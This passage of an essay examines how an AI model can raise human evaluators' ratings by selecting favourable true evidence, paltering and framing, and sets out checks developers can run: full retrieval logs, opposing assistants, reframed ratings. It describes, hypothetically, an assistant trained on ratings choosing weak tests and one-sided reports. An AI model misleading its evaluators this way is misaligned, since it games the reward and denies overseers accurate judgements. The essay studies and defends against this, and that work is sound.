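The evaluator can make this correction only if she knows how many reports there were, which ones the assistant was looking for, and what it would have done if it had not found them. If she knows that it always shows two favourable reports when it can, and it shows her only one, she should be nearly certain that the pump is noisy. This happens about 4% of the time, and the large fall in her confidence that the pump is quiet exactly balances, on average, the small rise in the other 96% of cases. The martingale property therefore holds for an evaluator who knows the rule.

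Usually she will be unsure of the rule. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the assistant drew two reports at random and that it picked the best two of ten. Her probability of quiet should not end up halfway between 0.5 and 0.208. Two random reports are both favourable only 26% of the time, while an assistant that picks can show two favourable ones 96% of the time. Seeing two is therefore evidence that it picked, and the probability of that rises from 0.5 to 0.79. Her probability of quiet should be:

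0.79 × 0.208 + 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27

This gives a rating of 5.35. Even a moderate suspicion should remove most of the rise.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that could create this kind of suspicion. The general warning was that language models may present information "in a biased or selective way". A more specific one also identified which side the AI was instructed to argue for. A reader of the specific warning knows which way to correct her belief, but not how far, because she doesn't know how much evidence the AI had to choose from.

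### Why silence should count against a seller

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sceptical buyers can force sellers to reveal everything. Suppose a laboratory gives every heat pump a noise score from 1 (loud) to 5 (nearly silent), and all five scores are equally common. A manufacturer can publish its pump's score or withhold it, but it can't publish a false one.

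If no manufacturer published its score, buyers would assume an average of 3, so manufacturers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. A silent manufacturer would then have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would leave the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the 2s would publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only manufacturers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers then know that a silent manufacturer has a 1.

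Unravelling stops if buyers are not sceptical. If they keep assuming that a silent manufacturer has an average pump, manufacturers with a score of 1 or 2 will stay silent, and buyers will overrate their pumps by 1.5 points on average. Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the manufacturer has a score to publish, whereas an evaluator often doesn't know what the assistant has read.

People tend not to be sceptical enough about withheld information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple version of this game in the lab and found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold.

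*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a similar experiment in which senders could disclose one or two attributes of the same thing. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious if they disclosed only one, but receivers were not. An assistant that gives exact figures for savings and never mentions noise could avoid suspicion in the same way.

Scepticism has a more basic limit when the sender has more evidence than it can show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. The customer can assume that he chose his best chart, but she still won't know what the others look like.

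*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this limit. A sender knew a hidden number, had N noisy signals about it, and could show a receiver up to K of them. The receiver tried to guess the number, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50. In theory, the sender shows the K highest signals, which become worthless to the receiver as N grows, like the two favourable reports in the table above.

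Senders did choose more favourable signals when they had more to choose from. Receivers became more sceptical as N grew, but their guesses were still too high in every version of the experiment. Their errors were about the same size whether senders hid signals or picked the best ones, but picking caused more error overall because it was much more common. A minority of senders refused to show high signals when the hidden number was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving people, but an assistant trained to raise ratings may not hold back in this way.

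Farina and colleagues told receivers both N and K, so the receivers knew about the selection and made these errors by reasoning badly about it. The heat pump evaluator would probably do worse, since nobody has told her that there were ten reports. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants consider only the information in front of them and treat its average as the average of everything, which is the mistake she makes with the two owner reports.

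### Steering someone who makes no mistakes

An evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the assistant chose its evidence can still approve more than she should. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this can happen, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. By law he must report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order.

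With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better by choosing one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three-sevenths of innocent defendants. The chance of a result pointing to guilt is then:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

After such a result, the probability of guilt is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of the time, and half the people she convicts are innocent. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

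Her average belief is still the same as her starting belief, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because she can only convict or acquit. A result that raises her belief to 0.5 leads her to convict, while one that lowers it to zero leaves him no worse off, because she was going to acquit anyway.

This matters for how developers collect ratings. The evaluator's rating on the ten-point scale changes linearly with her probability that the pump is quiet, so no choice of evidence can raise it on average if she reasons well and knows how the assistant chose. A thumbs-up is more like a conviction, because it depends on whether her probability reaches a threshold. Suppose she gives one when her rating is at least 6.5, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.5. The assistant can look up a noise test from a mild day, which all quiet pumps and a quarter of noisy ones pass.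 If her starting probability is 0.2, the chance of a pass is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and a pass raises her probability to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which is enough for a thumbs-up.

She now gives a thumbs-up 40% of the time, and half of those go to noisy pumps. A cold-weather test that perfectly separated quiet pumps from noisy ones would have earned a thumbs-up only 20% of the time. Training on her ratings therefore rewards the assistant for choosing the weaker test, even if it always reports the result honestly.

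Her belief after the mild-day test is fully warranted, so the developer won't find the problem by checking only whether her update was warranted. The developer also has to check which evidence the assistant sought. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in cases like this, the sender's best design leaves the receiver barely convinced when she approves and certain when she gives the answer the sender least wants. If evaluators are barely convinced whenever they approve and confident whenever they reject, the developer has some reason to look more closely.

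### Misleading people with true statements

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies how people palter to each other, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. The assistant would be paltering if the evaluator asked whether the pump is loud and it answered that two owners never hear it, while knowing that four others complained. If she never asked and it left out the complaints, that would be lying by omission.

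The work consisted of two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants according to Time magazine. An earlier version, *Artful Paltering* (2014), reports that paltering can help negotiators get more out of a deal. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that 52% of experienced negotiators on a Harvard Business School course admitted to paltering, and that participants considered it more ethical than lying.

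These numbers warrant some caution because one of the researchers is Francesca Gino. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is part of a project in which her co-authors can record where the data in their joint papers came from and whether they have decided to retract. The distinction between paltering and lying does not depend on the data, though, and it is useful for evaluating assistants because a fact-checker checking one sentence at a time will catch only the lies.

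An AI assistant can also produce far more facts in a few minutes than a human negotiator. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models moved opinions by an average of 8.34 points when told simply to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.60 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the largest effect of the eight instructions.

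The instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce more persuasion, about 0.30 points per extra claim. This link is less certain than the effect of the instructions themselves, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when models were instructed to concentrate on facts. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others.

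The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. That second test is weak, since the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

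If this is right, correcting every false statement would leave much of the persuasion in place. Every model had instructions to argue for one side, and checking claims one by one can't detect an unfair selection of true ones. The study also can't show whether people ended up better or worse informed. Participants rated policy positions, so a 10-point change may include changes in what they cared about.

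Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that telling a model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The two results are compatible. There is little true evidence for a false conspiracy theory, so a model that has to be accurate soon runs out of material. But there is plenty of true evidence on both sides of most political questions, and most heat pumps have at least two satisfied owners who could be quoted. A rule against false statements therefore probably protects people best on questions where the true evidence mostly supports one side.

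Language models given a goal don't always leave out facts that work against it. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly changed which facts the models included. In the worst case, a small Llama model, the balance of favourable and unfavourable facts shifted by the equivalent of one fact in about every eleven summaries. The goal had more effect on the order and wording of the facts.

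However, six facts fit easily into a summary, so the models could include them all. In Farina and colleagues' terms, K was as large as N. The JANUS results therefore provide little evidence about which reports an assistant would pick if it had fifty owner reports and room for only two.

Experience with an assistant may not be enough to make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on an always-correct model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-correct one 38%. The always-wrong model argued for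 false answers, which should be easier to notice than a one-sided choice of true facts. Someone who rates advice about a heat pump and never lives with one gets no feedback.

### Checking a conversation for selection

Unlike a customer in a furnace shop, the developer can record everything the assistant had available. The log should list the documents the assistant retrieved, the facts in them that bear on the recommendation, and which of those facts it passed on. It should also include the assistant's searches, because an assistant that looked up only the mild-day noise test would have no other noise results to omit. Software outside the assistant should keep the log, so that the assistant can't leave anything out of it.

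Suppose the log contains six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones. Giannouris and colleagues measure selection by the share of favourable facts included minus the share of adverse facts included:

2/6 − 0/4 ≈ 0.33

Reporting all ten would score 0. They then subtract the score of the same model's neutral summary, in case the model tends to leave out bad news even without a goal. The score weights every fact equally, so the developer still has to read the omitted facts. One report of a pump that kept a family awake all winter could matter more than three reports of a pleasant hum.

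An omission matters for the rating only if the missing information would have changed the evaluator's conclusion. The developer can test this by showing her the other eight reports and asking for a new rating. Once she has seen all ten reports, six favourable and four unfavourable, her probability of quiet should fall to about 0.165 and her rating to 4.82. Her new rating should be the same whether she first took the two reports at face value and said 6.5, or had already allowed for selection and said 5.04. The more her rating drops, the more the selection had misled her.

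Her rating can also rise. If eight of the ten reports were favourable, seeing all ten brings her probability that the pump is quiet to about 0.88 and her rating to 8.4. The assistant chose its two reports in the same one-sided way, but the full evidence supports an even better opinion of the pump. Selective information, as used here, must lead her to a conclusion the full evidence would not support, so the two reports do not qualify. A developer who wants to judge the assistant's habits, and not just this rating, should object to the one-sided choice in both cases.

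Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI arguing for conspiracy theories, which is some reason to expect that supplying omitted facts will work. The evaluator may still stick to her second answer, so the developer can again compare her with people who have not given one, this time by showing them all ten reports at once.

When there is too much evidence to read, the developer can give the same material to a second assistant with instructions to argue against the pump. Suppose this assistant shows two unfavourable reports whenever it can find them. An evaluator who sees two favourable and two unfavourable reports, and assumes all four were chosen at random, will arrive at a probability of 0.1. The correct figure, allowing for how both assistants chose, is about 0.14. Her error is now 0.04, compared with 0.29 when she had seen only the favourable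 reports.

The opponent's failures are also informative. If it searches all ten reports and can't find two complaints, the probability of quiet should rise to about 0.98, because a noisy pump hardly ever gets fewer than two complaints in ten reports. This is Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning again, but now someone has a motive to disclose the complaints. The evaluator can make this inference only if she knows that the opponent looked.

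With an opposing presenter, one assistant may argue better than the other, and both may ignore something that suits neither, such as the possibility that insulation would save more than any pump. An argument about noise can also make noise seem more important, so the developer should repeat the stipulated-fact questions afterwards.

### Which selection rules are acceptable

Selection alone is no reason to single out the assistant, because all information is selected. Farina and colleagues quote the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 that every newspaper is "the result of a whole series of selections". An assistant that recited everything it had read would be useless, and even two randomly drawn reports are a selection. But the developer can still ask which selection rules are acceptable, because the rule affects how much her rating should rise. Two randomly drawn reports justified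 a rise of 1.5 points, while the best two of ten justified a rise of 0.04.

A good way to test a rule for selecting evidence is to ask what the assistant would have shown if the evidence had pointed the other way. An assistant that shows the two most recent reports would have shown the same two regardless of their findings, but one that shows the two most favourable chooses them because of their findings.

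Showing one report from each side also fails this test, even though it sounds fair. Nearly every set of ten contains at least one of each, so a mixed pair should only move her probability of quiet from 0.2 to about 0.18. If she takes the pair for a random draw, she will lower it to 0.14. An assistant that always presents both sides equally will hide any imbalance in the evidence. It would do better to say that six out of ten owners found the pump quiet. This is shorter than quoting two of them and, in this example, gives her all the information the ten reports contain about the noise.

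Some one-sided reporting rules are fine if people know about them. For example, an assistant might always mention a report that a pump caught fire but never mention that another pump didn't. Missing such a warning would be much worse than reading an unnecessary one. Once the evaluator knows the rule, she can also be somewhat reassured when the assistant doesn't mention a fire.

Relevance is harder to judge. The assistant can reasonably leave out carbon emissions if the evaluator doesn't care about them, because they wouldn't affect her rating. But she may never have thought about emissions, and might care if someone mentioned them. An assistant that chooses facts according to her present weights would then keep those weights from changing. The developer could afterwards describe to her the rule for choosing facts, list the topics it left out, and ask whether she would have wanted to hear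 about any of them. Most people would probably accept a rule that skips topics they have said they don't care about, but be annoyed to learn that the assistant had left out four complaints.

Farina and colleagues doubt that a ban on selective disclosure could be enforced between people, because selection is hard to detect. A developer with a full log can detect much of it, but the log covers only what reached the assistant. If all ten reports came from the manufacturer's website, the manufacturer may have already chosen which ones to publish, so even an accurate count could mislead her.

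## Checking for the effects of framing

Suppose the assistant leaves nothing out. Its recommendation gives the heat pump's noise level, 45 decibels at one metre, and the expected savings, and the evaluator rates it 5. In the conversation, the assistant repeats these facts but starts with the savings and calls the noise "a low hum". She then rates the original recommendation again, at 6.5.

The change in ratings may come from framing, which is a choice of wording, order or emphasis that changes a judgement while the stated facts stay the same. A check for omitted facts would miss this. In the JANUS experiments, a goal affected how language models ordered and worded facts more than which facts they included, so a developer has reason to check for framing as well.

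### Equivalent facts and different emphasis

In equivalence framing, the speaker chooses between statements that give the same information. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and a patient who hears one figure can work out the other. In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses one consideration over another, as the assistant does by starting with savings. Someone who hears only how much a pump saves can't work out how noisy it is.

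Researchers have defined the word "frame" in different ways. Druckman (2001) lists several definitions, including a decision-maker's own conception of her options and their outcomes, and a set of principles for selecting and emphasising what matters.

The phrase "a low hum" is a borderline case. If nobody could fairly describe 45 decibels that way, the assistant has said something false, and a fact-checker can correct it. But if "a low hum" and "a constant drone" both fairly describe the sound, choosing between them is framing.

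### The disease problem

The best-known example of equivalence framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the students chose A.

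Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C is the same programme as A. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

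They explained it by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters less to them the further they are from that point. Suppose the value of saving n lives is √n, and the value of losing n lives is −√n. When the wording is about lives saved, the certain option is worth more:

√200 ≈ 14.1, compared with 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2

When it is about deaths, the gamble is less bad:

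−√400 = −20, compared with 2/3 × −√600 ≈ −16.3

Their full theory, prospect theory, also adjusts the probabilities. According to this explanation, both groups believe the same things about the programmes but value the outcomes differently. The psychologist David Mandel has since argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the two groups had different beliefs about what the programmes would do. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the frame changes beliefs or values even in the standard example.

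### A frame can carry information

People usually have reasons for describing something one way rather than another, and listeners can learn from the choice. Researchers call this information leakage. McKenzie and Nelson showed it in 2003 with a cup of liquid at the halfway mark. Speakers were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had started full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had started full.

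Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, conclude that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent as well as logically equivalent. Two descriptions are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker chose.

The evaluator may not know whether 45 decibels is loud for a heat pump, and "a low hum" suggests that it isn't. Suppose heating engineers use this phrase for 80% of pumps that turn out to be quiet in the bedroom and 20% of those that don't. If she trusts the assistant's choice of words as she would an engineer's, her probability of quiet becomes:

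(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

Her rating rises to 6.5. This is a belief update, but it is warranted only if the assistant chooses its words the way engineers do. If it says "a low hum" about every pump it recommends, she has learned nothing and should still say 5. People also choose words to sell things. Tversky and Kahneman mention that credit-card companies wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

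In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect without any difference in wording. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting a basketball player. Students who read that he had made 40% of his shots rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 on average, while those who read that he had missed 60% rated it at 3.42.

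Another group read one of these descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. The researchers then gave each estimate to another student. These students all read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, but they rated him 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

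Inference alone can produce a framing effect. The gap was 1.04 points, compared with 1.51 for the original wordings. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the wording also affecting people in other ways.

If people rely on wording because they don't know what is typical, experts should be less affected. Leong and colleagues tested this with 364 people online, who rated a player's free throws and took a quiz about professional basketball. The estimated framing effect was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong and 0.56 for those who got every question right. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference to the framing effect when they rated a medical treatment, described either as one that 85% of patients survived for at least five years or as one after which 15% died within five years. This is decent evidence, though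 the men in the study showed no framing effect for basketball whatever their score, and people who know a lot about basketball may differ from others in other ways.

The developer can use this result by telling the evaluator how loud other heat pumps are. If she knows that most of them make between 40 and 60 decibels, she can judge whether 45 is loud without relying on the assistant's adjective.

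### A frame can change the weights

In 1997 Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. The difference seemed to come from how important people thought public order was, not from which ideas came to mind most easily.

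On this account, a frame can change how much a consideration counts for the evaluator without changing what she believes about it. When the assistant mentions savings first, her weights may move to 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet, as in the heating-bills story, which would raise her rating to 6.5. This is a value change, though it may last only while the conversation is fresh in her mind.

### A frame can bring out something real

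The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even when the person knows both descriptions refer to the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who has to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter so his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. But he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Standard decision theory treats these preferences as inconsistent because they rank that act both above and below failing his people. Bermúdez thinks they can be reasonable because each description brings out a real aspect of the act, and these aspects call for different responses.

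The heat pump example is less tragic. The evaluator used to think of the sound as machinery outside her bedroom window. After hearing "a low hum", she may think of it as the sound of a warm house in winter. Both descriptions are true, and if thinking of the sound in the second way adds 1.5 points for her, her rating rises from 5 to 6.5. This counts as a value change because she has learned no new fact, but neither rating has to be a mistake.

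For most heat pumps, it seems right that someone who can see both aspects should weigh them together and arrive at one rating. This is less convincing for Agamemnon, who has already considered both descriptions and has no common scale for combining them.

### Telling the three apart

The questions that separate beliefs from values can also help detect framing effects. Each explanation in the table below accounts for a rise in her rating from 5 to 6.5. The third column gives her answer to the stipulated-fact question about a pump that certainly saves money and is certainly noisy. The last column gives her rating of the real pump after she learns that the developer chose the assistant's wording and order by tossing a coin.

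| What the frame did | Probability of quiet | Saves money, noisy | After learning about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested that the pump is quiet | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moved her weights to 7.5 and 2.5 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Brought out a welcome aspect of the sound | 0.2 | 6.5 if she thinks of it as a hum, otherwise 5 | 6.5 |

Because the coin picks the phrase at random, the wording reveals nothing about the pump. The coin should have less effect on her weights or on how she thinks of the sound. She might still lower her rating because she feels manipulated, so the developer should look at all the answers together.

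A stipulated-fact question also has to be worded somehow, and "noisy" frames the sound as much as "a low hum" does. That is another reason to play her a recording of it.

With more evaluators, the developer can copy the design that Leong and colleagues used. One group hears either "a low hum" or "a constant drone" and estimates how loud a typical heat pump is. A second group reads both phrases, receives those estimates, and rates the recommendation. If the second group's ratings differ depending on which phrase produced the estimates they received, inference is enough to create the effect. If they don't differ, but people who hear only one phrase still give different ratings, a change in weights or a newly noticed aspect becomes a more likely explanation.

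### How the presentation of AI answers affects people

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* tested the effect of tone. Its 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI answer. The researchers had a language model rewrite each answer in a hedged, neutral or confident tone while keeping the content the same. Hedged answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure", and confident ones included words such as "undoubtedly".

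Participants moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones. Neutral answers also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but confident answers did not. Overconfidence may put people off, as the researchers suggest, but their analysis compared neutral and confident answers only with hedged ones, so it did not test the difference between neutral and confident answers.

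Reacting to tone can be sensible, because a person who hedges is usually less sure. In this experiment, though, the hedges carried no information about accuracy. The researchers assigned the tone, and the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct. Participants didn't know this. The developer of a real assistant would have to check whether its hedged answers are wrong more often than its confident ones. If they are, an evaluator who trusts the hedged answers less is learning from the tone.

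The experiment also compared brief and detailed answers, and the detailed ones moved people about 3.7 points further. But the detailed answers contained extra facts, citations and statistics, so the difference is not purely a framing effect.

An assistant can also add irrelevant details, such as a story about an owner who repainted his utility room while the engineers were at work. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) studied such details with 379 participants, many of whom judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each of ten rounds had a 45% chance of producing a clue against the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of one against the innocent suspect, and a 25% chance of one that pointed to neither.

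Participants knew these figures. A clue against one suspect should move an undecided person from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6, and a clue that points to neither should have no effect. Yet participants changed their estimates after 76.3% of the irrelevant clues, and these estimates were off by 0.142 on average. The error fell to 0.051 when a message that there was no new clue replaced the irrelevant details. Participants who solved the same problem with coloured balls instead of suspects had an error of 0.103.

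The irrelevant clues favoured neither suspect, but they tended to pull estimates back towards 0.5, so people lost some of what they had already learned. If the same thing happened to the heat pump evaluator, her probability of quiet might rise from 0.2 to 0.3 while her probability of savings fell from 0.8 to 0.7. These changes would cancel out, leaving her rating at 5. If the stories were only about noise, her rating would rise to 5.5 without any evidence that the pump is quiet.

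This prediction is uncertain because participants in the experiment typically started near 0.5, so they may have been returning to their starting point. If so, an evaluator who starts at 0.2 might drift back to 0.2.

### Opposite frames for different evaluators

To test whether presentation affects the ratings, the developer can write a favorable and an unfavorable version of the recommendation and randomly assign each evaluator to read one. The favorable version starts with the savings and calls the noise a low hum, while the unfavorable one starts with the noise and calls it a constant drone. Both give the same figures, and someone who doesn't know the ratings should confirm that neither adds or omits a fact.

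Suppose 100 people read each version, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

√(2²/100 + 2²/100) ≈ 0.28

A gap of one point would therefore be strong evidence of a framing effect, while a gap of half a point could still be due to chance. To learn whether the wording or the order causes the effect, the developer needs two more versions, one that starts with savings but says "drone" and one that starts with noise but says "hum".

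A gap between groups that read different versions shows only that the framing matters, not which version people should have read. For comparison, the developer can add a group that sees just the figures and hears a recording. This would not settle whether any presentation is neutral in principle.

### Both frames for the same evaluator

Comparing groups can't show whether the frame changed this evaluator's rating. To find out, the developer can have her rate the opposite version blind a few days later. Suppose she rates it 3.5. He can then show her both versions, explain that they describe the same pump, and ask for one rating.

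Seeing the whole problem at once is sometimes enough to settle a choice. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices about money at the same time. In the first, 73% took a certain gain of $240 and, in the second, a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Another 3% took the opposite option in both. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether you win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined gambles, all of them chose the better pair.

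Showing an evaluator both frames can itself affect her ratings. In the basketball experiment, students who read both "made" and "missed" rated the player about 0.8 points higher on average than students who read only one, and Leong and colleagues think the double description may be part of the reason. The version she reads first may also have more influence, so a developer with several evaluators should vary the order.

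Asking an evaluator to watch out for the wording may not help much. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math". This sentence states that the two groups are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 adults read a report with sentences like this, or with the groups reversed, and then said which group was naturally better at maths.

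Among people who did not name one of these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when the sentences made boys the standard, and 35% did when they made girls the standard. Among those who named one, the figures were 51% and 29%. But noticing the sentences reduced the framing effect only when the sentences involved a stereotype that people could reject. An evaluator who reads that a pump is "as quiet as a gas boiler" has no such reason to resist the suggestion that boilers set the standard for quiet.

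Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in a review of linguistic framing that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. So the developer could ask the evaluator to describe the pump as a dissatisfied owner would, without inventing any facts, and then rate the recommendation.

### Rating it again after a delay

The developer can also ask her for another rating a week later, showing her only the figures and the recording. If she goes back to about 5, she probably gave the higher rating because she had just heard the assistant's presentation. If she still says 6.5, she may have adopted the new view or may just remember her score.

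A return to 5 does not prove that the evaluator's original change was a value change. She may have inferred from "a low hum" that the pump was quiet and then forgotten it. The developer should therefore repeat the belief and stipulated-fact questions. It should also have some evaluators who never heard the assistant's presentation rate the recommendation after the same delay.

### When both frames still give no stable answer

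She may compare the two versions carefully and still say 6.5 when she thinks about savings and 3.5 when she thinks about noise. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this can happen. They write that it is not obvious which preference a person should give up in the disease problem.

They suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" The developer can help her answer this about the heat pump by arranging for her to spend a few nights near a running unit. This could settle the matter if she was unsure how the noise would affect her. It won't always work, because a frame can also change the experience. Someone who thinks of the noise as a drone may sleep worse than someone who thinks of it as a hum.

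If she remains divided, the developer should ask her to explain both ratings. She may reveal a factual question that somebody can still check, such as whether the sound carries through her bedroom wall. Or she may understand the facts and have good reasons for both ratings, as in the situation Bermúdez describes. Then there may be no single correct rating, and an average of 5 would suggest a settled opinion that she doesn't have.

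The developer can record the range from 3.5 to 6.5 and rely only on comparisons that have the same result under both frames. Suppose her weights are 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet under the savings frame, and the reverse under the noise frame. Another pump, with a 0.6 probability of saving money and a 0.1 probability of running quietly, would get 4.75 under the savings frame and 2.25 under the noise frame. She prefers the original pump under both frames, so the developer can use that preference.

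But a pump with a 0.2 probability of saving money and a 0.8 probability of running quietly would get 3.5 under the savings frame and 6.5 under the noise frame. Which of the two pumps she prefers depends entirely on the frame, so the developer should treat the comparison as undecided. He shouldn't favour the original pump because its 6.5 was her latest rating, since the assistant could have got a 3.5 by talking about the noise first.

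## Judging cases where learning changes what a person values

Suppose the evaluator has the heat pump installed and lives with it for a winter. By spring she knows how it sounds at night, and she also cares less about silence than she did in the autumn. Even if she answered every belief question and stipulated-fact question perfectly, the developer might not know whether she had learned how much silence matters or whether living with the noise had just weakened her wish for it. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to judge changes like this. One proposal is to ask what she would want if she knew all the facts.

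### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" and irrational if it would fade. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, while nobody praises or scolds her. Loeb (1995) describes it as roughly the greatest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic.

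Suppose a conversation left the evaluator feeling that it was fussy to mind noise, and her weight on quiet fell from 5 to 2.5. The developer could have her review the evidence about noise and sleep, along with her own memories of bad nights. If her weight then returns to 5, the lower weight fails Brandt's test and the developer can disregard it. If it stays at 2.5, the lower weight passes, even if the assistant bullied her into it.

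In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what his informed self would advise, meaning what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The focus on advice matters because information can change a person's tastes. In an example from *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), an informed self who has tasted many good wines may want an expensive bottle for herself, but not for her actual self, who has an untrained palate and would get too little out of it.

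The theories also differ in how much information they require. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton and the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick appeal to full or perfect information, while Brandt requires only established facts. A developer could at least attempt Brandt's test.

### The same facts, pictured differently

*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the drive to work would take fifty minutes. The professor could read the number, trace the route on a map, or imagine sitting behind a lorry in the heat. Each represents the commute accurately, but they may well affect his desires differently. Velleman objects that facts can be represented vividly in many ways, none of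 them ideal. The facts alone therefore don't determine which desires would survive the therapy.

The heat pump evaluator could run into the same problem. Suppose the developer shows her the expected savings in a spreadsheet and plays her a recording of the pump in a dark bedroom at three in the morning. Her weights settle at 3 for savings and 7 for quiet. With her original probabilities, she rates the recommendation:

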